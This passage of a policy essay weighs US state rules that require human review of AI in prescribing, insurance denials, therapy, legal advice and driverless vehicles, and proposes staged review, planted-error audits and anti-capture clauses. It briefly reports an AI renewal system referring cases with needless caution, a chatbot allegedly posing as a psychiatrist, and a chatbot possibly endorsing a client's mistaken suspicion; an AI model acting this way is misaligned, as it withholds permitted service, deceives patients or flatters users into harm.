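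The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they would have missed anything it failed to ask about or the patient got wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing medical records. It rightly compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. The state's slides list better use of records among the improvements to the pilot. An argument in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy publication, suggests that pharmacists are a cheaper source of information. A pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and Doctronic's system can't.

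Doctronic also employed the reviewers. The company gains if its physicians agree with its AI, although the physicians might lose work once the AI needs fewer checks. The state has begun an independent evaluation, and there is some reason to want one. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, whose authors included the company's two founders, in which the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. The 91% in Utah is well below that, though it doesn't contradict the study, because urgent care and renewals are different tasks.

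The harm test is inconclusive so far. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but a physician had checked every request, so this is little evidence of how safe the AI is on its own. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

There is equally little evidence of benefit. The state has anecdotes about service in several languages and at any hour, and plans to measure most benefits in later phases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Even if both numbers are right, the service prevents harm only among people who would otherwise have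 run out of their medicine, and is just more convenient for patients whose own doctor would have renewed the prescription the next day.

### Less review, or none?

"Without human review" only loosely describes where the pilot is heading. If the AI kept passing 28% of requests to physicians, and physicians sampled 5% to 10% of the rest, they would still review about a third of all requests. This arrangement resembles Moehring's suggestion to send people only the harder cases.

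The 28% could change, however. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more after physicians found some of its caution excessive. Tuning might remove some of the 87 needless referrals, but it could also approve some of the 193 cases that physicians thought were rightly referred. The published results predate any such change. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes the caution and says officials "aren't rushing" to reduce it. TechTarget also reports a warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

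### Who objected

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The board had warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patients' safety, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. That reply does not address the financial interests of Doctronic, which saves money when review ends, or of physicians, who may lose patients.

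It is unclear how much physicians would lose. Doctronic's application describes renewals as an administrative burden that contributes to burnout, and doctors do this work between appointments, often without a fee, so they seem to have little reason to protect it. But a renewal request can also lead to a paid visit.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote in June that a refill request may reveal a worsening condition or an overdue test. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and it urged the board to oppose renewals without a physician's approval until independent evidence supports them. This is a good objection by the standards of most professional lobbying, because the college specifies what could go wrong and what evidence would settle the matter. However, its warning about automation bias is also a reason to doubt the physician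 review it wants to keep.

Doctors objected, but so did Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no medical practice to protect, which told the state that renewals require individual judgment and aren't safe to treat as low-risk paperwork. The complaints test therefore doesn't point to protectionism here, although all the critics described possible injuries rather than actual ones.

Utah does worse on the reviewer test. According to Doctronic's application, the state has extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists, yet the contract calls for physicians to review the AI. Pharmacists can send a renewal back to a Doctronic physician, but they can't do the review themselves. Utah should be able to explain why a nurse practitioner who is trusted to renew a prescription can't check a renewal made by software.

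On the equal-standard test, the first phase is much stricter with the AI than with doctors, whose renewals nobody checks before they reach the pharmacy. That is defensible for a new system that would repeat the same mistake with every patient. It would be harder to defend as a permanent rule if the AI kept agreeing with doctors as often as doctors agree with each other.

Every renewal carries a physician's name, even in the later phases, when a physician may never have seen it. That could make the physician one of Elish's moral crumple zones. Mello thought the contract was unclear about who is accountable if the AI's errors injure someone. The state has since changed the pilot's terms to clarify liability. Companies must now either insure against the AI's mistakes or carry the risk themselves, so the firm that can fix the software should bear at least some of the cost.

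The pilot does best on revision. The state has already changed the 250-prescription rule and dropped two drugs. The pilot's first term ran only to October 2026, and extending it required a new decision. In October, the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One lets Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Success at renewing drugs that doctors chose is poor evidence that an AI can diagnose a skin condition, so it makes sense that the new pilot starts with its own physician checks.

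Utah's physician check looks protective as a temporary rule. A permanent rule requiring a physician for every renewal, even for vitamin C, would need better evidence than 22 shared objections per 1,000 requests.

### Refusals of insurance coverage

Washington's SB 5395 does well on the tests that can be applied from its text alone. It requires a person for refusals, where a mistake can deprive a patient of treatment, and lets software approve care. Physicians and other licensed health professionals may do the review. Unlicensed clerks can't refuse care as medically unnecessary either, so the law doesn't single out machines. Patients stand to gain from the law, as do the medical and hospital associations that helped develop it.

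It is harder to know whether the reviewers will read the files. Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months at 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time doctors over those two months. SB 5395 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in a second. A regulator could therefore get a fair idea of whether an insurer is complying by comparing its number of denials with its reviewers' hours.

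Careful review might also help patients even if reviewers catch no errors. If reading a file properly costs the insurer $25, refusing a $20 medical test no longer saves money, so the insurer may simply approve it. The correction test would miss this benefit, but a harm test comparing patients in Washington with patients elsewhere could detect it. Some of the extra approvals would be for unnecessary care, which would raise premiums.

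Appeals can reveal wrongful refusals, but they are easy to misread. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 80. The 80% reversal rate covers only a tenth of the refusals. Depending on how many of the 900 unappealed refusals were wrong, the insurer wrongly refused anywhere from 80 to 980 requests. The insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor's office sends a document it left out the first time, in which case the reviewer made no mistake on the original file. To judge the law, Washington would need someone to re-examine a sample of unappealed refusals from before and after it took effect, as Michigan re-examined its fraud findings.

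### AI therapy

Illinois, Nevada and Rhode Island limit AI therapy, and Colorado and Maine bar AI from communicating therapeutically with a therapist's clients. Such a ban leaves no AI decision for a therapist to correct, so the correction test applies only to the part of the law that lets therapists review treatment plans drafted by AI. The ban itself has to be judged on the harm test, and the result depends almost entirely on what AI therapy is compared with.

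Someone who can't find or afford a therapist can still describe their problems to a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a ban keeps 1,000 people from using a supervised therapy program. If 200 of them see a therapist instead, 300 get no help and 500 turn to a general-purpose chatbot, the ban does good only if the gains to the 200 outweigh the losses to the other 800. These numbers are invented, and the true split could differ greatly between teenagers in crisis and adults with mild anxiety.

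Reports of harm from chatbots need the same care. An injury to someone using a companion app is a reason to regulate companion apps. It is weaker evidence about a program built for therapy, which might be safer or might just have had fewer users. Trials of therapy chatbots are limited too. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list can show that it beats no treatment, which matters a great deal to the 300, but not that it is as good as a therapist. If the researchers read the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong, the trial tested a supervised chatbot.

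The bans look weakest on the task test, since "therapeutic communication" covers both a breathing exercise and a conversation about suicide. The Pennsylvania suit over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a psychiatrist suggests a narrower rule, in which a state forbids software from claiming a license it doesn't have without deciding whether software may help an anxious person.

### Legal advice from chatbots

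A 2026 New York bill concerns chatbots that give advice reserved for licensed professions. It uses the professions' existing boundaries, which counts against it on the task test. In New York, the work reserved for lawyers includes telling a debtor which boxes to tick on a one-page form, as the Upsolve case showed. The bill also does poorly on the reviewer test if only a licensed lawyer can make the advice lawful.

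Supporters can cite measurements of how often AI gets legal questions wrong. These are useful, but they need to be compared with how people fare without AI. Solicitors got about one in five wills wrong in the British test, and most defendants in New York's debt cases lose by default. A chatbot that gave bad advice a fifth of the time might do worse than a lawyer and still leave most of those defendants better off, but it would do real harm to someone who would otherwise have gone to legal aid.

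Accuracy tests also tend to use clear questions with known answers, unlike the questions people in trouble ask. Graciela Dela Torre is alleged to have asked ChatGPT whether a lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. An AI could score very well on questions about the law of settlements and still agree with a client's mistaken suspicion. In a fairer test, ordinary people would describe their own problems and lawyers would grade the advice without knowing its source, much as experts graded the wills.

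The best argument for some rule is the burden that filings can put on other people. Dela Torre's former insurer says it had to answer more than 60 filings. Even accurate disclosures about a chatbot's error rate wouldn't give someone who weighs only their own costs a reason to consider the other side's. Courts could address the burden directly by penalizing baseless filings, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

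### A person on board

Rules that require a human operator in a driverless truck or taxi differ from the other mandates because the operator has only seconds to act and almost never needs to. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver, who was looking away from the road. One crash can't show how many others safety drivers have prevented, but this one suggests that requiring an operator may not ensure that the operator pays attention.

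Paying an operator also cancels much of the saving from automation, so the rule needs to prevent a lot of harm to be worth its cost. Crash data can show whether it does, but fatal crashes are too rare to give a quick answer. If human drivers have one fatal crash in every 80 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Crashes that cause minor injuries are far more common and give an answer sooner. The comparison has to cover the same kinds of road and weather, since a taxi fleet that avoids highways and snow will look safer than drivers who can't.

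Results for driverless taxis also don't show whether trucks need a human operator. A loaded truck takes longer to stop, does more damage in a crash, and drives mostly on highways. A single human-operator rule for both would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

The two-person rule for US freight trains predates the current dispute over AI. It does well on the equal-standard test because it requires a second crew member whether a person or software is running the train. The harm test is harder to apply because nearly all US freight trains carry two people, leaving few one-person trains for comparison. Europe runs freight trains with one person, but its trains are usually much shorter, so a lower accident rate there wouldn't show that the second crew member is unnecessary in the US. The most useful evidence would be accidents per million train-miles by crew size on similar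 track, along with how long crews took to deal with a breakdown or a blocked crossing, since part of the second person's job begins after something has gone wrong.

### The verdicts so far

| Mandate | Suggests protection | Suggests protectionism | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah: a physician checks each AI renewal | Task, complaints and revision tests; some corrections | Reviewer test, since only physicians may check | The right answer in disputed cases; what patients would have done without the service |
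| Washington: only a licensed professional may refuse care | Task, reviewer and equal-standard tests | Little in the text | Re-examined refusals that nobody appealed; reviewers' hours per refusal |
| Colorado and Maine: no therapeutic communication by AI | Possible harm to people in crisis | Task test, since mild and severe cases get the same rule | Where people go when they can't use an AI program, and how they fare |
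| New York bill: advice reserved for licensed professions | Burden of bad filings on opponents and courts | Task test; reviewer test if only lawyers can approve | Blind grading of advice to ordinary users, compared with lawyers and with no help |
| Human operators in driverless vehicles | Severity of possible crashes | Cost of the operator, if crash rates are no better with one | Crashes per mile on similar roads, with and without an operator |
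| Two-person freight crews | Equal-standard test | Nothing clear without outcome data | Accidents and recovery times by crew size on similar track |

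## How can a law produce the evidence it lacks?

Legislatures often vote on a review mandate before anyone knows how often the AI is wrong or how often a reviewer would notice. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reported that Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether a sepsis algorithm is good enough at 95% accuracy, or at 80% or 70%, and had no answer. Requiring a reviewer's signature won't answer that question by itself, but a mandate might if it also specifies who records what, starting with the first case.

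### Check everything, then a sample

In a staged design, a person checks every decision at first, then only a random sample if the AI's measured error rate is low enough. Utah's pilot works roughly this way. The hard part is choosing how many cases the first stage needs.

Suppose a legislature will accept serious errors in up to 1% of decisions. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 decisions, the true rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But most good software would fail this test. An AI that makes serious errors in 0.5% of decisions, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows some errors works better. If the test allows up to 20 serious errors in 3,000 decisions, an AI with a 1% error rate passes less than 4% of the time, while one with a 0.5% error rate passes about 92% of the time.

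Reviewers should record their own decision before they see the AI's. Otherwise their agreement may reflect automation bias or fear of a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the story included no AI, 56% sided with the patient suing the radiologist, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree when an AI flags something.

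The closest precedent is the supervised period that some states require before a nurse practitioner can work alone. These states set the period in hours, which is a poor model for software because hours measure time worked, not results. A company can also replace its software overnight, whereas the nurse practitioner remains the same person, so a record of good performance should count only for the version that produced it.

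Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft bill on November 24 that is stricter about sampling. According to Nonalgorithmic, "meaningful review" would mean that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Checking a sample wouldn't count, nor would review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. That would rule out anything like Cigna's 1.2-second denials. AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary, audited agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. The drawback is that even software with ten years of excellent results would still need a temporary agreement to act without review.

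### Planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, someone can insert cases with known mistakes into their queue and count how many they catch. The cases use invented patients so that no one gets the wrong drug. Real errors can't provide this measurement because nobody has counted the missed ones.

Suppose reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, or 60%, and correct 90 real errors over the same period. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the AI made about 150 real errors and the reviewers missed about 60. If the planted errors were easier to spot, the reviewers missed more than 60. The estimate therefore depends on who writes the planted errors. An employer has a reason to write easy ones, and a profession defending its role has a reason to write the kind its members are good at catching. A state agency could copy mistakes that the AI has made before. It should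 also plant some unusual but correct decisions, to see how many the reviewers wrongly change.

Planted errors also help with the problem of paying reviewers to stay alert when real errors are rare. In the earlier example, careful checking cost a reviewer $10 of effort per case and caught half the errors. If one case in 20 is a planted error, careful checking finds 2.5 of them in every 100 cases. A bonus of $400 for each one found then covers the effort, however rare real errors become. (The employer would also have to deduct something for rejecting correct decisions, or reviewers would do best by rejecting everything.)

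### Lotteries and published records

States chose when to free nurse practitioners from supervision, which made the effects harder to measure. A legislature can avoid this problem by starting the new rule at different times in different counties, in an order drawn by lot. It can also randomize individual cases, as Sweden's breast-screening trial did.

Randomizing cases is better for measuring errors. If patients come to harm in 1.5% of unreviewed cases and 1% of reviewed ones, a trial needs about 7,700 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If both rates are a tenth as high, it needs about 78,000 in each group. Randomizing counties is better for measuring prices and the number of people who go without care, since those depend on the whole local market.

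The state should then publish, for each version of the software, how often reviewers overrode it and how often patients came to harm. State laws may have to require more disclosure themselves. Nonalgorithmic reports that from December 28, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health-record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before using a tool.

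### A sample clause

An expiry date makes a legislature look at the results, but someone usually benefits if it fails to act. If the duty to review simply lapses, AI companies gain from delay. If the duty continues, the reviewers do. The clause can avoid favoring either by stating in advance which result leads to which outcome. A clause for prescription renewals might read like this:

1. A reviewer checks each of the first 3,000 renewals in a group of similar drugs before it takes effect. Anyone with authority to renew those drugs may be a reviewer, and so may anyone who passes a test on past cases.
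2. A panel that the state appoints grades the AI's original decisions, mixed with 3,000 ordinary doctors' renewals, without knowing which are which. If the AI made no more than 20 serious errors, review falls to a random 10% of renewals, which the state selects.
3. If any batch of 1,000 sampled renewals contains 13 or more serious errors, full review resumes.
4. Half of the counties, drawn by lot, keep full review for an extra year. The state plants 200 errors there and publishes the share that reviewers catch.
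5. A new version of the software must pass a test on stored cases before it replaces the old one.
6. The clause expires after four years. A year earlier, an evaluator with no income from AI companies or from review work reports on the results. If the legislature doesn't vote by the expiry date, full review applies if reviewers in the lottery counties prevented at least one serious error per 500 reviews. Otherwise, only the 10% sample continues.

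Under the third rule, software that is wrong 0.5% of the time would trigger full review in about one batch in 500, and software that is wrong 2% of the time would trigger it in 96% of batches. At $15 a review, the last rule implies that preventing a serious error is worth at least $7,500. A legislature might choose a different number, but it would have to make that choice openly.

For a company that handles 50,000 renewals a year, full review would cost $750,000 a year and the sample would cost $75,000. If grading also costs $15 a decision, the first stage would cost about $135,000 for each drug group. The 1% limit is arbitrary until the panel has graded the doctors. If the doctors make serious errors in 2% of renewals, the limit is stricter than the standard they already meet. Some drugs are used so rarely that collecting 3,000 renewals would take years, so the state would have to pool them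 with others.

### Exams and a residency for software

In November 2025, Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that governments license clinical AI much as they license clinicians. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would take the equivalent of national board exams, then work under supervision in selected health systems, a stage the proposal compares to a medical residency. A license would list the tasks the AI may do, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. The AI would be retested every year on updated tests. A regulator could put it on probation, and developers would become liable for the tasks it does with more autonomy.

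Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases.

The exams probably wouldn't screen out many models, since leading ones already do well on medical exam questions. The supervised stage matters more. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, to show that good results reported by a vendor don't guarantee the same in a hospital's own patients. But supervision of nurse practitioners was often a formality, and supervision of software could easily become one too unless someone measures what the supervisors catch.

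### Who has to prove what

When evidence is lacking, the side with the burden of proof loses. Engstrom and Knowlton quote a president of the Florida Bar who would relax the rules for nonlawyers only on "clear and compelling empirical data" showing little or no risk to the public. They answer that such data are hard to collect while most of the country treats the work as a crime. They also argue that lawyers have had almost a century to show that nonlawyers harm clients and haven't done so, and suggest that the burden should perhaps fall on those who defend the current rules. In Texas, the Supreme Court seemed ready in 2024 to let paraprofessionals help low-income people in some cases, but it paused the plan after many comments questioned whether nonlawyers could do the work well.

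Engstrom and Knowlton also object to requiring nonlawyers to match lawyers. They compare this to buying a car. The Mitsubishi Mirage has 205 driver deaths per million registered vehicles, while the Mercedes E-Class has zero and costs about four times as much. Both are legal, and many people sensibly buy the Mirage. This argument is stronger for cars than for AI, because car buyers can look up crash records, but patients can't know an AI's error rate unless someone publishes it.

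AI developers can also argue that the law prevents the evidence from being gathered, because nobody can show how software performs without human review if the law always requires that review. The best reason to treat AI developers differently from nonlawyers is scale, since software repeats a mistake with everyone it serves until somebody notices.

Suppose an update raises the AI's rate of serious errors to 2%. Under the sample clause, a batch of 1,000 sampled renewals represents 10,000 renewals in all, so the AI would make about 200 serious errors before the batch was complete, whatever the company's size. If grading the batch takes another two weeks, the AI would make about 40 more at a company with 50,000 renewals a year and about 3,800 more at one with 5 million. For a large company, fast grading protects patients more than a bigger sample does.

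The burden of proof can reasonably grow with the number of people exposed to the AI. A company that wants to run 3,000 supervised cases shouldn't have to prove much. To run millions without full review, it should have to show the results of those 3,000. If the results are good, a profession that still wants a person to check every case should have to show what errors its members catch.

This arrangement would miss some harms. A drug interaction that kills one patient in 50,000 has only about a 6% chance of appearing in 3,000 cases, and a slowly worsening disease may not show up for years. For harms like these, a legislature has to decide without data who carries the risk. When the harm is irreversible, it makes sense to put the burden on the developer, who can keep studying the software after release.

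### Model bills against protectionism

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, writes model bills for state legislatures. Its model bill *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would let states license AI companies as health care providers. The findings in the August version state that oversight should protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft posted by ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, has the same wording. The draft was not among the 13 health policies that ALEC approved at its 2026 annual meeting.

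Much of the Cicero bill resembles the staged design. A new license is normally provisional for at least two years, and the state may require physicians to confirm a set number of cases before it relaxes review. To get a full license, the AI must perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human provider. Companies must report injuries and submit performance reports every year.

Other provisions make evidence harder to get or use. The state may cap a new company's number of patients, but the cap doesn't count consenting patients who meet any of several "high-need" criteria, such as having multiple chronic conditions, if a physician vouches for them. These are among the patients whom errors would probably harm most. Companies must keep a copy of each version of their software for two years so that the state can replay a decision. The August version exempts components that a company can't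 access, such as another firm's language model, even though such a component may have made the decision. An earlier version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, didn't have this exemption.

The most disputed provision covers rules that restrict what licensed AI may do or make it harder to enter the market. Such a rule needs the votes of two-thirds of an advisory board, plus written findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that no less restrictive rule would deal with it. ALEC's draft contains the same requirement. The board has nine members, so a restriction needs six votes. Four seats go to health professionals, one to a member of the public, and four to experts in fields such as health technology, AI or ethics. The four experts can together block any restriction, because the other members have only five votes, and the section on membership doesn't exclude people who work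 for AI companies. Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, which adapted an earlier Cicero text, had the same problem with an eleven-member board, since a restriction needed eight votes and only seven seats were for non-experts. It also made the board "not subject to dissolution", so the board had no expiry date of its own.

The Cicero bill would make it hard for doctors to capture the board, but more because of how it allocates seats than because of the two-thirds rule. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, enough to meet a two-thirds requirement on their own. The four health professionals on Cicero's board are a minority, so they couldn't pass a restriction by themselves even under an ordinary majority rule. The extra vote that the two-thirds rule requires mainly protects AI companies from stricter rules. The state official in charge can loosen a rule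 without the board's approval and can suspend one company whose results get worse, but raising the standard for all companies could need six votes.

The bill also presumes that AI services are lawful unless someone identifies a specific, data-backed risk. If the state misses its deadline for deciding on an application, the company can get a temporary license by swearing that it meets the requirements. The bill caps damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) argues that the cap and the two-thirds rule plainly serve AI companies. Cicero Institute's own marketing is consistent with this, as *Unleashing Clinical AI* presents the framework as a way to protect entrepreneurs from "turf wars". In its favor, the two-thirds rule also makes it harder for the first licensed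 AI companies to win rules that keep out later ones.

Physicians' groups have proposed defaults that favor physicians. The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution submitted to the association's private-practice section, calls for model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It doesn't mention any evidence that would change that position. The association's existing policy defines the "qualified human" who should oversee AI as a licensed physician, which leaves out nurse practitioners and pharmacists. In June it adopted a policy against replacing physicians with autonomous AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The association's October framework was more open, proposing that AI should earn clinical authority "through evidence"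 and keep it by performing well, according to Nonalgorithmic.

A clause against capture could take that principle further than either side has. It would require the same majority and the same published findings to tighten a rule as to loosen one, and it would not let anyone vote on either change if they earn money from AI services or from reviewing them.
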